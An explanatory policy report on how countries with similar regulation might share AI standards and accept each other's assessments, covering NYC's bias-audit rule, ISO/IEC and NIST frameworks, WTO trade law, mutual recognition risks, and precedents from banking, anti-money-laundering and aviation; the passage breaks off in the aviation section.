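# Shared AI Standards Among Countries With Similar Regulation: Safety, Security, Ethics and Assurance

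## What are AI standards and assurance, and why do differences between countries matter?

A technical standard is a document that sets out in detail how to build, manage or test something. Standards exist for screw threads and electrical plugs, and more recently for artificial intelligence. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, though many firms follow them anyway because their customers insist.

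Assurance means checking claims about an AI system and giving other people grounds to trust those claims, for example through testing, audit or certification. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides this into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against a benchmark, and communicating the findings to the people who have to rely on them.

Standards and assurance matter across borders because companies can easily sell AI products abroad, but each country has its own laws. A company that sells one program in five countries may face five sets of rules and five views of what counts as an adequate test.

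### The law, the standard, the assessment and the accreditation

People discussing AI rules often confuse four separate things. To see how they differ, suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and passes some on to a recruiter.

Employers must not discriminate unlawfully, but the law seldom specifies what an engineer should compute. The employment law firm Ogletree explains that in the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives rise to two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others, regardless of the employer's intent. Ogletree distinguishes both theories from adverse-impact analysis, a statistical method for measuring whether outcomes differ between groups.

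A standard sets out this kind of method. New York City has set one out in a binding rule rather than a voluntary document. Its Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) specifies the calculation. The auditor works out the share of applicants in each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group to get the impact ratio. If the tool selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.70.

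The city could have chosen another measure, such as the error rate: the share of suitable applicants in each group whom the tool wrongly rejects. Suppose that exactly 60 of the men and 42 of the women were suitable, and that the tool found every one of them and passed nobody else. Its error rate is zero for both sexes, and its impact ratio is still 0.70. So the same tool, on the same data, looks perfect by one measure and suspect by the other. (Somebody also has to decide who counted as suitable. Often the only evidence is a record of past hiring, which may itself be biased.)

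The vendor, the employer or an outsider might carry out the assessment. A procedure that shows whether a product or organisation meets a stated requirement is formally called a conformity assessment. In an illustrative case in the UK guide, a company that has built its own sifting tool hires an outside auditor, who agrees the scope with staff, obtains data and access to the system, and finds that the model favours applicants from a certain area. Home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so the auditor helps the developers correct the model. New York requires an independent auditor. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers for employers, rules out anyone who works for the employer or the vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a direct financial interest in either company.

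Accreditation is official confirmation that a testing or certifying body is competent. In Britain it comes from a single national body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). New York City keeps no list of approved auditors, and auditors there need nobody's approval. Britain is not far ahead in accrediting AI assurance. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies sell AI assurance in the country, and the quality of their services is "currently unclear". Some certificates of competence in AI assurance existed when the roadmap was published, but none were issued by a UKAS-accredited organisation.

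One of these layers can change while the others stay the same, as is now happening in the United States. For nearly 50 years, employers and federal agencies relied on federal guidelines to judge whether a hiring procedure had an unlawful disparate impact (Daily Report, *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, 2026). New York designed its calculation to be consistent with them. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines' reading of the Civil Rights Act is unconstitutional. The federal employment commission has since proposed withdrawing them and sent the proposal to the White House for review (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). The official timetable in the National Law Review projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027.

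Withdrawal would not repeal New York's rule or change how an impact ratio is calculated. This is encouraging for anyone who wants shared standards, because two governments that disagree about what discrimination is could still agree on the calculation and decide separately how to use the result.

### Process standards, test standards and thresholds

The word "standard" covers documents with very different purposes. A process standard describes how an organisation should manage risk. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a firm manages its AI, including who is responsible, how staff identify risks and what happens when something goes wrong. A certificate against it is evidence that the firm has orderly processes, but not that a given hiring tool treats women fairly.

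A test standard describes how to measure, and the New York scheme shows how many decisions that involves. Auditors there may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and may pool records from several employers who were hiring for different kinds of job. They must not use software to guess an applicant's race or sex. But DCWP has set no requirement for statistical significance, and none for the test data that auditors can use when there are too few real records, so two honest auditors could examine the same tool and publish different ratios. Luis Aranda, an economist at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that works on common policies, made the general complaint at a standards summit in 2026. White's report on the event, *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, quotes Aranda as saying that standards describe what good looks like, "but they don't tell you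 how to measure good".

A threshold sets how much risk is acceptable. Under the federal guidelines, a rule of thumb treats an impact ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact, so a tool that scored 0.70 would fall below the threshold. New York's Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no threshold. Employers must publish the ratio, but the law doesn't require them to act on it, however low it is (other laws against discrimination still apply). The UK guide asks "Is some bias acceptable?" and refers readers to the same two ISO/IEC documents on bias that it lists under test methods. One of them is a technical report, a type of ISO document that provides information but imposes no requirements.

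When ministers announce that their countries have aligned on AI standards, it helps to know which kind of standard they mean. Agreement on process standards is probably the easiest to reach, because it leaves each firm and government to decide the difficult questions for itself.

### Safety, security and ethics

Safety here means keeping an AI system from doing serious harm to people, whether it malfunctions or does what a malicious user wants. Security means protecting the system itself, including its training data and its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), from theft and tampering. Governments use these terms more loosely. Britain's AI Safety Institute renamed itself the AI Security Institute in 2025 but kept working on dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a model could help make chemical weapons is safety work by the definitions above, but American officials now describe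 it as national security work.

Ethics concerns how a system treats people, even when nobody gets hurt. It covers whether the system is fair, whether anyone can explain its decisions, who is accountable for them, and how people can challenge decisions that go against them. Four of the five principles in the British government's 2023 policy on AI concern ethics, and the other combines safety, security and robustness.

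Assurance means checking an AI system's safety, security or ethics. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research by Thinks Strategy and Insight for the British government, notes that organisations within the UK use the same assurance terms to mean different things, and that usage also differs between countries. Some apparent disagreements between regulators may therefore be differences in terminology.

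Security is the easiest of these to measure, because a tester can attack a system and count the successes, although the count depends on the attacker's skill. Safety is harder, because a tester can check whether a model answers questions about a dangerous laboratory procedure, but the risk depends on how much further a real person would get with the model's help than without it. Specialists call that difference uplift and are still working out how to measure it. The US government's draft guidance on the subject is open for comment until 22 February 2027, according to NIST, the federal measurement agency.

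Measuring whether an AI system is ethical first requires a choice of values. For example, statistics can't be used to settle whether it is fair to pass fewer women if fewer suitable women applied, and legislators in Paris, Seoul and Washington may well disagree about it. Setting safety thresholds also requires a choice of values, because a laboratory can roughly estimate the chance that a model will help someone cause a disaster but can't determine how much of that risk a society should accept.

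### The bodies that write standards and run tests

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for most of the world's industries. Their members are national bodies, one per country, such as the British Standards Institution for the UK. In 2017 the two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) runs its secretariat. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International among the outside organisations with access to the committee's documents. SC 42's programme ranges from basic vocabulary through data to the trustworthiness of AI systems (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

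CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are also national bodies. Unlike ISO and IEC, they can write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, each supporting a particular EU law. The EU's AI Act depends on these standards for much of its technical detail.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, issues voluntary guidance for firms, such as its AI Risk Management Framework. Its AI centre has had three names in three years: the US AI Safety Institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025, and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name fits an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand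 causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use the old term. Documents from before the latest change carry the name CAISI.

The centre tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. In February 2026 it launched a programme on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists "industry-led development" of agent standards as the programme's first aim. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, adds two tasks that matter to partner governments: guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" abroad, and working for American dominance of international standards. The centre may also be moving closer to the president.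 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials are to work from the White House.

CAISSI is one of several AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. Britain founded the first in 2023, and several now cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes develop test methods that standards committees can use, but unlike ISO, they do not issue formal standards.

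### Who gains from common standards, and who may lose

Exporters have the most obvious interest in shared standards. With a common test, the company with the hiring tool could commission one audit and show it to customers in London, Toronto and Singapore, instead of paying for another expensive audit in each place. The British roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, which found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms avoided the scheme because of the cost. A common AI standard with a similarly slow and expensive procedure could shut small firms out of every market at once.

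Robert Dickens, a lawyer interviewed in *Setting the standards for AI* (Mulrenan, 2026), sees "very substantial inconsistencies" between the new AI laws, but also some shared core principles. Sara Rendtorff-Smith, who heads the OECD's AI division, told the 2026 summit that fragmented rules would mean significant compliance costs, barriers to deployment across borders and less innovation. Her judgement is informed, though her organisation exists to promote common policies. These effects are plausible, but White reports no figures with her remarks, and the size of the effects is unknown.

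Shared standards also help small regulators, because a government with few AI specialists can adopt a test it could not have written. They help people who use foreign AI too, which in most countries includes nearly everyone who uses the strongest models. A hospital or employer that buys an American system gets evidence in a form its own advisers understand.

Countries that want stricter rules have more to fear from shared standards. If every country must accept the same threshold, the least demanding government can veto a stricter one, and a country that keeps a tougher rule of its own will have to defend it against complaints that it obstructs trade. A country that sets stricter rules alone may also lose investment. In April 2026 Roland Busch, the chief executive of Siemens, warned that the company would favour the US and China for investment unless the EU eased its rules on industrial AI.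 Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, told Mulrenan that the threat, which concerned €1 billion, showed a real risk of firms choosing countries with lighter rules. He may be right, but a company lobbying for looser rules has a strong incentive to make such threats, so they are poor evidence of where it will invest.

Others who would lose from shared standards are less likely to say so publicly. An unusual local requirement protects local vendors who already meet it, and it gives work to laboratories and consultants who repeat tests already done elsewhere.

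Governments do not need identical laws to get most of the benefits. They can accept each other's assessments, which is one form of mutual recognition, or decide that a foreign rule achieves the same result as their own, which is called equivalence. The first of two questions is whether they will do so. The most likely candidates are places whose regulatory systems already look somewhat similar, mainly the EU, the UK, the US, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Can they agree on common standards for AI, and would the agreement cover thresholds or only process?

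The second question is who should write the technical detail. Officials could write it, or the law could set aims and penalties and leave the detail to industry, which knows the systems better. But choosing the error rate over the impact ratio partly decides what counts as discrimination in practice, and the person who makes that choice may be an engineer who works for the company selling the tool.

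## How can regulators accept each other's standards and tests?

Regulators can cooperate on standards and tests in at least eight ways. The table lists them roughly by how hard it would be for a government to back out, starting with the easiest. This isn't quite the same as ranking them by how much the government concedes.

| Means | What a regulator gives up | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Some time and some secrecy | That its partners describe their rules honestly |
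| Crosswalk | Nothing in law | That the mapping is accurate |
| Joint testing | Sole control over how to run the test | The partner's testers, and their discretion |
| One international standard | Freedom to write its own technical detail | The committee that wrote the standard |
| Equivalence decision | Its insistence on its own rule, until it withdraws the decision | That the foreign law works and foreign officials enforce it |
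| Mutual recognition of assessments | Its own check before a product goes on sale | Foreign assessors and whoever accredits them |
| Mutual recognition of rules | The power to apply its own rule to imports | The judgement of foreign legislators, now and later |
| Common authority | The decision itself | An institution in which other countries can outvote it |

The first three help officials understand each other but do little for companies. The vendor of the hiring tool, for example, would still have to satisfy every regulator separately.

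### Exchanging information, mapping frameworks and testing together

Governments exchange much information about technical rules through a committee of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members. A member must notify the others of any draft rule that departs from international standards and may significantly affect trade. It must do so early enough to take their comments into account.

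The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, and China raised a formal concern in March 2022 (Azevedo, 2025, *From transparency to standards*). China thought the definition of an AI system was too broad and wanted the EU to drop a requirement to give market surveillance authorities access to source code. The EU answered that the definition was technology-neutral and drew on the OECD's, and that an authority would have to make a reasoned request before seeing any code. China later questioned the assessment procedures and the penalties, which the EU also defended. Azevedo estimates that by June 2025 members had notified more than 500 measures on digital products and raised formal concerns roughly 50 times. Azevedo also finds that the discussions tend to stay superficial. Exporters still get early warning of new rules.

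A crosswalk is a table that maps the requirements of one framework onto those of another. In October 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published one of the main examples in AI, which links NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to AI Verify, IMDA's testing framework and software toolkit. It was the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another, according to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). Japan's AI safety institute worked with NIST on two more in 2024, first on terminology and then on concepts. The Korean crosswalk, NIST (2024), covers the 67 verification items in a Korean guidebook on trustworthy AI. Singapore's second, NIST (2025), deals with generative AI.

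One row of the original crosswalk, NIST (2023), shows the limits of the method. It maps an American item on having effective, transparent policies for managing AI risk to 17 Singaporean items under nine headings, including reproducibility, fairness and human oversight. A firm can't tell from the row whether meeting all 17 would fully satisfy the American item.

Agencies differ on how much the crosswalk achieves. IMDA announced that the two frameworks "are aligned", and MDDI said the exercise had achieved interoperability. *Explaining the Crosswalk*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as a guide to using one framework to meet the criteria of the other. NIST warns on its list of *Crosswalk Documents* that including a crosswalk implies neither endorsement nor comprehensive coverage. NIST's description seems right, because a crosswalk saves a compliance team a lot of reading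 but doesn't exempt anyone from a test. Both frameworks are voluntary, so there were no legal duties for this crosswalk to remove.

In joint testing, two or more governments test the same system and compare what they find. AI safety institutes have done this several times. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024) notes that the digital economy agreement between the UK and Singapore provides for collaborative testing of AI. The results of joint testing need not be binding. Its main value may be that each government learns how good its partner's testers are before it has to rely on them.

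### One international standard, with trade law behind it

Governments can also adopt a standard that an international committee has already written. In 2024, for example, Australia's national standards body adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the process standard for managing AI. Countries that do this give up some control over technical details, though each still decides whether to make the standard compulsory.

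Trade law pushes governments toward shared standards. The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* defines a technical regulation as a mandatory rule for a product. If a member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, the member must base the regulation on that standard or the relevant parts of it.

The agreement makes an exception where the standard would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate objective. It gives climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as examples. The exception could be wide for AI. A government that wanted hiring tools to pass a bias test could argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is ineffective for that purpose, because a firm can follow it without measuring bias. The agreement also exempts the specifications that governments set for their own purchases, so a health ministry buying an AI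 system for its hospitals can set its own requirements.

When a member bases a regulation on an international standard, other members must presume that the regulation isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade, unless they can show otherwise. This presumption covers only regulations with an objective that the agreement names: national security, preventing deceptive practices, and protecting health, safety or the environment. Members may pursue other objectives, such as fairness, but on a plain reading a rule against discrimination wouldn't get the presumption that a safety rule would, even if both were based on ISO standards.

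The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. This is a problem for countries that want to write standards only with similar countries. A body that admitted only the EU, the UK, Japan and a few others would count as regional. Even if its standards were excellent, other members would have no duty to build on them, and regulations based on them would probably not be presumed to avoid unnecessary obstacles to trade. ISO is open enough to count as international, but China takes part in it.

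A larger doubt is that the agreement may not apply to most AI, because it covers goods and excludes services. A scanner or car with AI in it is a good, but a hiring tool that runs on the vendor's servers and that employers use in a browser looks much more like a service.

One argument for including it is that the EU notified the AI Act under this agreement, and the draft covered both standalone systems and those built into physical products. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, applies the WTO appeals body's test for technical regulations. According to Azevedo, Soprana argues that the Act meets this test because it applies to identifiable products, lays down their characteristics and is mandatory.

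Azevedo is less sure, because the duties in the Act depend on how risky a system is. In a dispute over seal products, the appeals body held that rules about how something is made count only if they have a sufficient link to the product's characteristics, and it is unclear whether the Act's approach meets that test. A later panel in a palm oil case took a broader view and treated "renewable" as a characteristic of a fuel. One could perhaps treat an AI system's risk level the same way.

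None of this makes a service count as a good. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, concludes that classifying all generative AI as goods is "legally and strategically untenable", and starts from the rules on services. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers WTO rules in general poorly suited to the technology. The EU's notification doesn't settle the matter, since a government may notify a draft out of caution.

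AI that customers use over the internet seems more likely to count as a service than as a good. If so, the duty to build on international standards covers the AI in a car but not the most capable models, which most customers use online. Enforcement is weak even for goods, because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019.

In 2021, Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* proposed extending the rules on international standards to services, starting with agreements between two countries or a small group. Countries have begun to do something like this. Azevedo counted five trade agreements with provisions on AI in 2024, most of them about cooperation on frameworks for trustworthy AI. The EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement has since entered into force, on 1 February 2026. The two economies traded €83 billion in services and €48 billion in goods in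 2024, according to the European Commission's *EU–Singapore Digital Trade Agreement enters into force* (2026).

In the text of the agreement, published by the Council of the EU, the parties promise to "endeavour" to use mechanisms for recognising each other's conformity assessments. In "emerging areas of mutual interest", they promise to try to do so for services as well, which is useful because the WTO agreement doesn't cover services. But they promise only to try, and the article names no test, assessor or AI product. The agreement mentions AI elsewhere, as a subject for cooperation under a separate partnership. This fits Sekine's observation that the EU doesn't promote AI governance through its trade agreements.

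### Accepting foreign rules and foreign results

WTO members need only give "positive consideration" to treating each other's rules on goods as equivalent to their own.

The best digital example is the European Commission's power to decide that a foreign country protects personal data adequately, which lets firms send data there without further safeguards. The EU's top court struck down two such decisions on the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance law. After each ruling, companies on both sides of the Atlantic had to find another legal basis for their daily data transfers. The Commission adopted a third decision in July 2023. An AI firm that relied on an equivalence decision would run a similar risk of losing its legal basis.

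Under mutual recognition of assessments, each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's test results. For example, a New York auditor could calculate the hiring tool's impact ratio for women as 0.70, and a regulator abroad could accept that figure, then ban the tool for falling below four-fifths. The two governments would need to agree only on how to calculate the ratio and who is competent to do so. For countries with similar but not identical laws, mutual recognition looks like the most promising of the eight approaches.

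The WTO agreement encourages governments to accept each other's test results for goods. Members must accept foreign results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. They may ask for consultations about whether the assessors are competent and will remain so, and must take accreditation into account as evidence. They may also limit acceptance to assessors whom the exporting country has designated. But the agreement forbids treating suppliers from one country less favourably than those from another in a comparable situation, so a government that accepted British results and refused equally reliable Brazilian ones would risk a complaint.

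The Common Criteria, the scheme for certifying the security of computer products, already works by mutual recognition among members that include the United States, Japan, South Korea and several EU countries. Even these friendly governments don't fully trust each other's laboratories with the most demanding checks. They accept each other's certificates only up to a fairly modest depth of examination, unless they have jointly written the requirements for that type of product.

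Developers change AI products all the time, a problem that computer hardware mostly doesn't have. The WTO agreement limits reassessment of a modified product to what is needed to confirm that it still complies. That is sensible for a router with a new casing, but it is harder to know which tests to repeat on a language model, because a small round of extra training can change behaviour unrelated to the training's purpose. A recognition agreement for AI would have to specify which version a certificate covers and which changes invalidate it.

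Mutual recognition of rules goes further, because it lets a product that is lawful in one country be sold in the other. The EU does this for many online services. Under its E-Commerce Directive of 2000, a provider mainly follows the law of the member state where it is established, and other members can restrict the service only on limited grounds, such as public health or consumer protection. EU members also share a court and a large body of law, and the arrangement is hard to accept without these. For example, if a country banned hiring tools that scored below four-fifths (0.80) but recognized New York's rules, it would have to admit a tool that scored 0.70, because New York allows it.

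The tightest option is a common authority that decides for all participating countries. Under the AI Act, the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models for all 27 member states, through its AI Office. Those states had already pooled power in many other fields. Outside the EU, regulators of products such as aircraft and medical devices have come closest to such arrangements.

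### How much could recognition save?

In an invented example, five countries each require a $200,000 assessment of the same AI product. In each assessment, 70% of the work is the same everywhere and 30% concerns local law. If the vendor has to start afresh in each country, it pays $1,000,000. If the countries accept each other's assessments of the common part, it pays $200,000 for a full assessment in one country and $60,000 for the local part in each of the other four. The total is $440,000, a saving of 56%.

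More generally, if *n* countries each charge the same amount and a share *s* of the work is common, the vendor saves *s*(*n* − 1)/*n* of its original bill. When 70% of the work is common, the vendor saves 35% with two countries and 63% with ten, and it can never save more than 70%. Each additional country therefore adds less to the percentage saved, while increasing the common share continues to raise it. If the five countries aligned their tests until 90% of the work was common, the bill would fall to $280,000.

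The 70% figure is an assumption and may be too high. If the countries agreed on process standards but not on how to measure anything, the common share might be 30%, and the vendor would save only 24%.

### The lenient assessor

A second invented example shows a serious weakness of recognition. Suppose assessors in one of the five countries pass 20% of the unsafe systems they examine, while assessors in the other four pass 5%. Firms submit 100 unsafe systems whose flaws all fall under the common part of the assessment, so no local check would catch them.

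With separate assessments, five unsafe systems reach each of the strict markets and 20 reach the lenient one. If the countries recognize each other's assessments, a firm needs to pass only once. If every firm then goes to the lenient country, 20 unsafe systems reach all five markets. The error rate in the strict markets quadruples, even though those countries haven't changed their own assessors.

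Most of the damage comes from firms being able to choose where they are assessed. If they picked a country at random, the average error rate would be 8%. Even honest firms may pick the lenient country, because many won't know that their system is unsafe but will know where the assessors are quick and easy to satisfy. Brookings expected a common auditing framework to create an international market for AI audits and improve their quality and price. It might, but firms usually pay for their own audits, so assessors can also compete by being lenient, and strict ones may relax to keep their clients.

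The result is worse if a firm that fails in one country can try the next. If the assessors' mistakes were independent, an unsafe system that tried all five countries would have about a 35% chance of passing somewhere (1 − 0.8 × 0.95⁴), compared with 20% in the lenient country alone. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because a flaw that is hard to find in one country is also hard to find in another, so the real figure would probably be between 20% and 35%.

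Something similar has happened on the web. A browser accepts a site's identity if any certificate authority on a long list has vouched for it, wherever that authority is based. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which somebody used to spy on people in Iran. The cause was bad security rather than leniency, but one weak firm had put browser users everywhere at risk. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the firm went bankrupt within weeks. Google later pushed authorities to record their certificates in public logs so outsiders could spot false ones.

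Regulators can't identify a lenient assessor from pass rates alone. Suppose two countries each assess 1,000 systems, of which 100 are unsafe, and pass all 900 safe ones. If the lenient country also passes 20 unsafe systems and the strict one passes 5, their totals are 920 and 905. Regulators who saw only these totals could attribute the gap to better applicants in the lenient country.

Peer review would reveal more, because reviewers from the other countries could send the assessors systems with planted flaws and count how many they pass. Out of 20 such systems, lenient assessors would pass four on average, and strict assessors would pass one. Lenient assessors would still pass one or none by luck about 7% of the time and look strict, so the reviewers would have to repeat the exercise with new flaws that the assessors hadn't seen. Such checks may matter more in AI than in older industries,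 because accreditation hardly exists yet for AI assurance, even in Britain.

A bad review achieves little if other countries must go on accepting certificates, so each government also needs the right to suspend recognition. Suspension protects the market, and the threat of it gives the lenient country a reason to improve, since its assessors would lose their foreign business. Suspension should also cover certificates already issued, or unsafe systems will stay on sale. A government might misuse this power to protect its own firms, so countries could agree in advance what justifies suspension, such as a failed review. The WTO agreement also gives members a milder option by letting them carry out reasonable spot checks on goods.

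Shared incident data would catch flaws that the reviewers hadn't thought of. Suppose half of the unsafe systems cause one reported incident each within a year. The lenient country's certificates would lead to ten incidents and each strict country's to two or three. If the incidents were spread across five markets, each regulator would see about two from the lenient country and perhaps one from any other country, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. Pooling their reports would make the pattern much clearer, provided that each report includes the assessor's name and the version of the system.

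Regulators should share failed assessments too, so that firms cannot quietly try one country after another. Firms will reasonably object that a shared record could expose trade secrets, or count against a system they have since fixed. Regulators could share the record only with each other and their assessors, and add an entry when a firm fixes the flaw.

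## What has made shared rules work in finance, aviation and medical devices?

People who want common AI standards often point to finance, aviation and medical devices, which have had shared international rules for decades. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) offers two financial bodies as models: the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets rules on bank capital, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which deals with money laundering. Other proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that regulates American brokers.

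| Field | Who writes the rules | Who checks | What happens to those who don't comply | How long agreement took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | Central banks and bank supervisors | National supervisors check banks, and other members review each country's rules | The supervisor can act against a bank; a country gets a bad published grade | 13 years from the committee's first meeting to its first capital rules |
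| Money laundering | Governments, through FATF | Experts from other governments | FATF may list the country, and foreign banks pull back | Nine months for the first 40 recommendations |
| Aviation | A UN agency sets minimums; national regulators write the detail | The regulator in the manufacturer's country, then regulators elsewhere | Regulators can ground an aircraft or restrict a country's airlines | Five weeks for the founding treaty in 1944; the US–EU agreement took effect in 2011 |
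| Medical devices | Regulators, who consult industry | Private auditors whom the regulators supervise | The manufacturer can lose access to the market | About 25 years from the first forum to a proven single audit |

### Bank capital

The central bank governors of ten rich countries set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed, according to the committee's own history. Brookings mistakenly says that G7 leaders created it after the 2008 financial crisis. In July 1988 the committee agreed its first rules on bank capital, which is, roughly, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk, by the end of 1992. Virtually every country with internationally active banks adopted the rules, including many that had no seat on the committee.

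The Basel Committee's decisions "have no legal force", according to its *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026). Members promise to put the standards into national law and may set stricter rules. Since 2012, teams from other countries have reviewed whether each member's rules match the agreed text.

Reviewers have been willing to embarrass powerful members. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, the second-worst of four grades. Eight of the 14 parts of the EU's rules were fully compliant, but one failed outright because it exempted banks from a capital charge on certain derivatives. Central Banking's *Basel Committee* reports that the United States was graded "largely compliant" on the same day. Mondaq's *The Basel Committee Issues Report Assessing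 the US Implementation* shows that two of the 13 parts of the US rules were nevertheless materially non-compliant.

Publishing these grades seems to have had some effect. By the end of 2014, many members under review had already amended their rules. The trade site Risk.net's article *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment* later counted 98 flaws in national versions of Basel III, the rules that followed the 2008 crisis, and found that regulators had dealt with most of them.

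Adoption of the last part of Basel III has been slower. The Basel Committee completed it in 2017 and wanted it in force by January 2023. At the end of September 2025, the committee found the new credit risk rules in force in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions and the market risk rules in nearly 40%.

The United States is the most important holdout. A 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements for its largest banks by about 19%, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*. The banks campaigned against it, the Federal Reserve's leadership changed, and in March 2026 regulators replaced it with a proposal that would cut requirements for the very largest banks by about 4.8%. Michael Barr, the only Fed governor to vote against the new version, warned that departing from the Basel standard on market risk could start a global race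 to the bottom. R Street, which opposes uniform international minimums, thinks markets determine the right level of capital better than regulators do.

Barr's warning already looks reasonable. According to *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026), the Commission plans to change its market-risk rules permanently to keep European banks on equal terms with American ones. So a voluntary system can align countries' rules for decades and still loosen quickly when its largest member changes its position.

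The Basel committee has also let banks use their own models to calculate the capital they need, for market risk from 1996 and for loans under Basel II. Suppose a bank has $8 billion of capital and its loans count as $100 billion under the standard weights, giving a ratio of 8%. If the bank's own model treats the loans as safer and counts them as $60 billion, the ratio rises to 13.3% with the same loans and capital. After the financial crisis, the committee found a "worrying degree of variability" in such calculations. It responded with an output floor, which stops a bank's total from falling below 72.5% of the standard figure and would bring this bank's ratio down to 11%. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that American regulators have rejected the floor, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions about its own.

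Even faithful adoption of the rules does not guarantee good supervision or stable banks. The peer reviews compare legal texts but do not assess how well supervisors do their jobs. Credit Suisse reported a core capital ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, far above the minimum, but needed a rescue the following March after customers lost confidence and withdrew their money.

### Money laundering

The G7 leaders and the president of the European Commission founded FATF in July 1989 to fight the laundering of drug money, and invited eight more countries to join, according to FATF (1990). FATF published its 40 recommendations in April 1990. Governments agreed so quickly partly because the recommendations described the kinds of laws and institutions countries should have, without the numerical detail of the Basel rules.

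FATF members review each other's systems. If a review finds serious weaknesses, FATF officials draft an action plan with the country, as Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025) explains. A country on the "grey list" has promised to fix its weaknesses by an agreed date. FATF calls on governments to demand extra checks on transactions involving countries on the "black list", or to take stronger countermeasures. In October 2026, FATF took Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list and kept Iran, North Korea and Burma on the black list, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

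Grey-listing works because foreign banks expect more compliance work and legal risk when they deal with a listed country, so some cut back even though the listing doesn't forbid any transaction. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country that produces $50 billion a quarter, that is $650 million to $1.3 billion. Only 40–70% of the loss comes back after the country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

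The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies and put the fall in inflows at 7.6% of GDP, while several older studies found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of publishing the list from the effect of what investors had already learned during the review, which may explain part of why the estimates differ. They warn that their results don't show whether listing reduces money laundering. A government could get off the list by passing the laws FATF wants, then rarely enforce them.

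The penalty falls mainly on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the loss of inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. FATF's 2016 review gave the United States the lowest possible grade for transparency about who really owns companies, but FATF did not grey-list it. Brookings is right that FATF's standards aren't voluntary in practice, at least for small countries.

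### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Chicago Convention, which 52 countries signed in 1944, created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). ICAO now has 193 members and sets minimum safety standards. If one member certifies an aircraft as fit to fly under rules that meet those standards, the others must recognise the certificate. Members that depart from a standard must tell ICAO.

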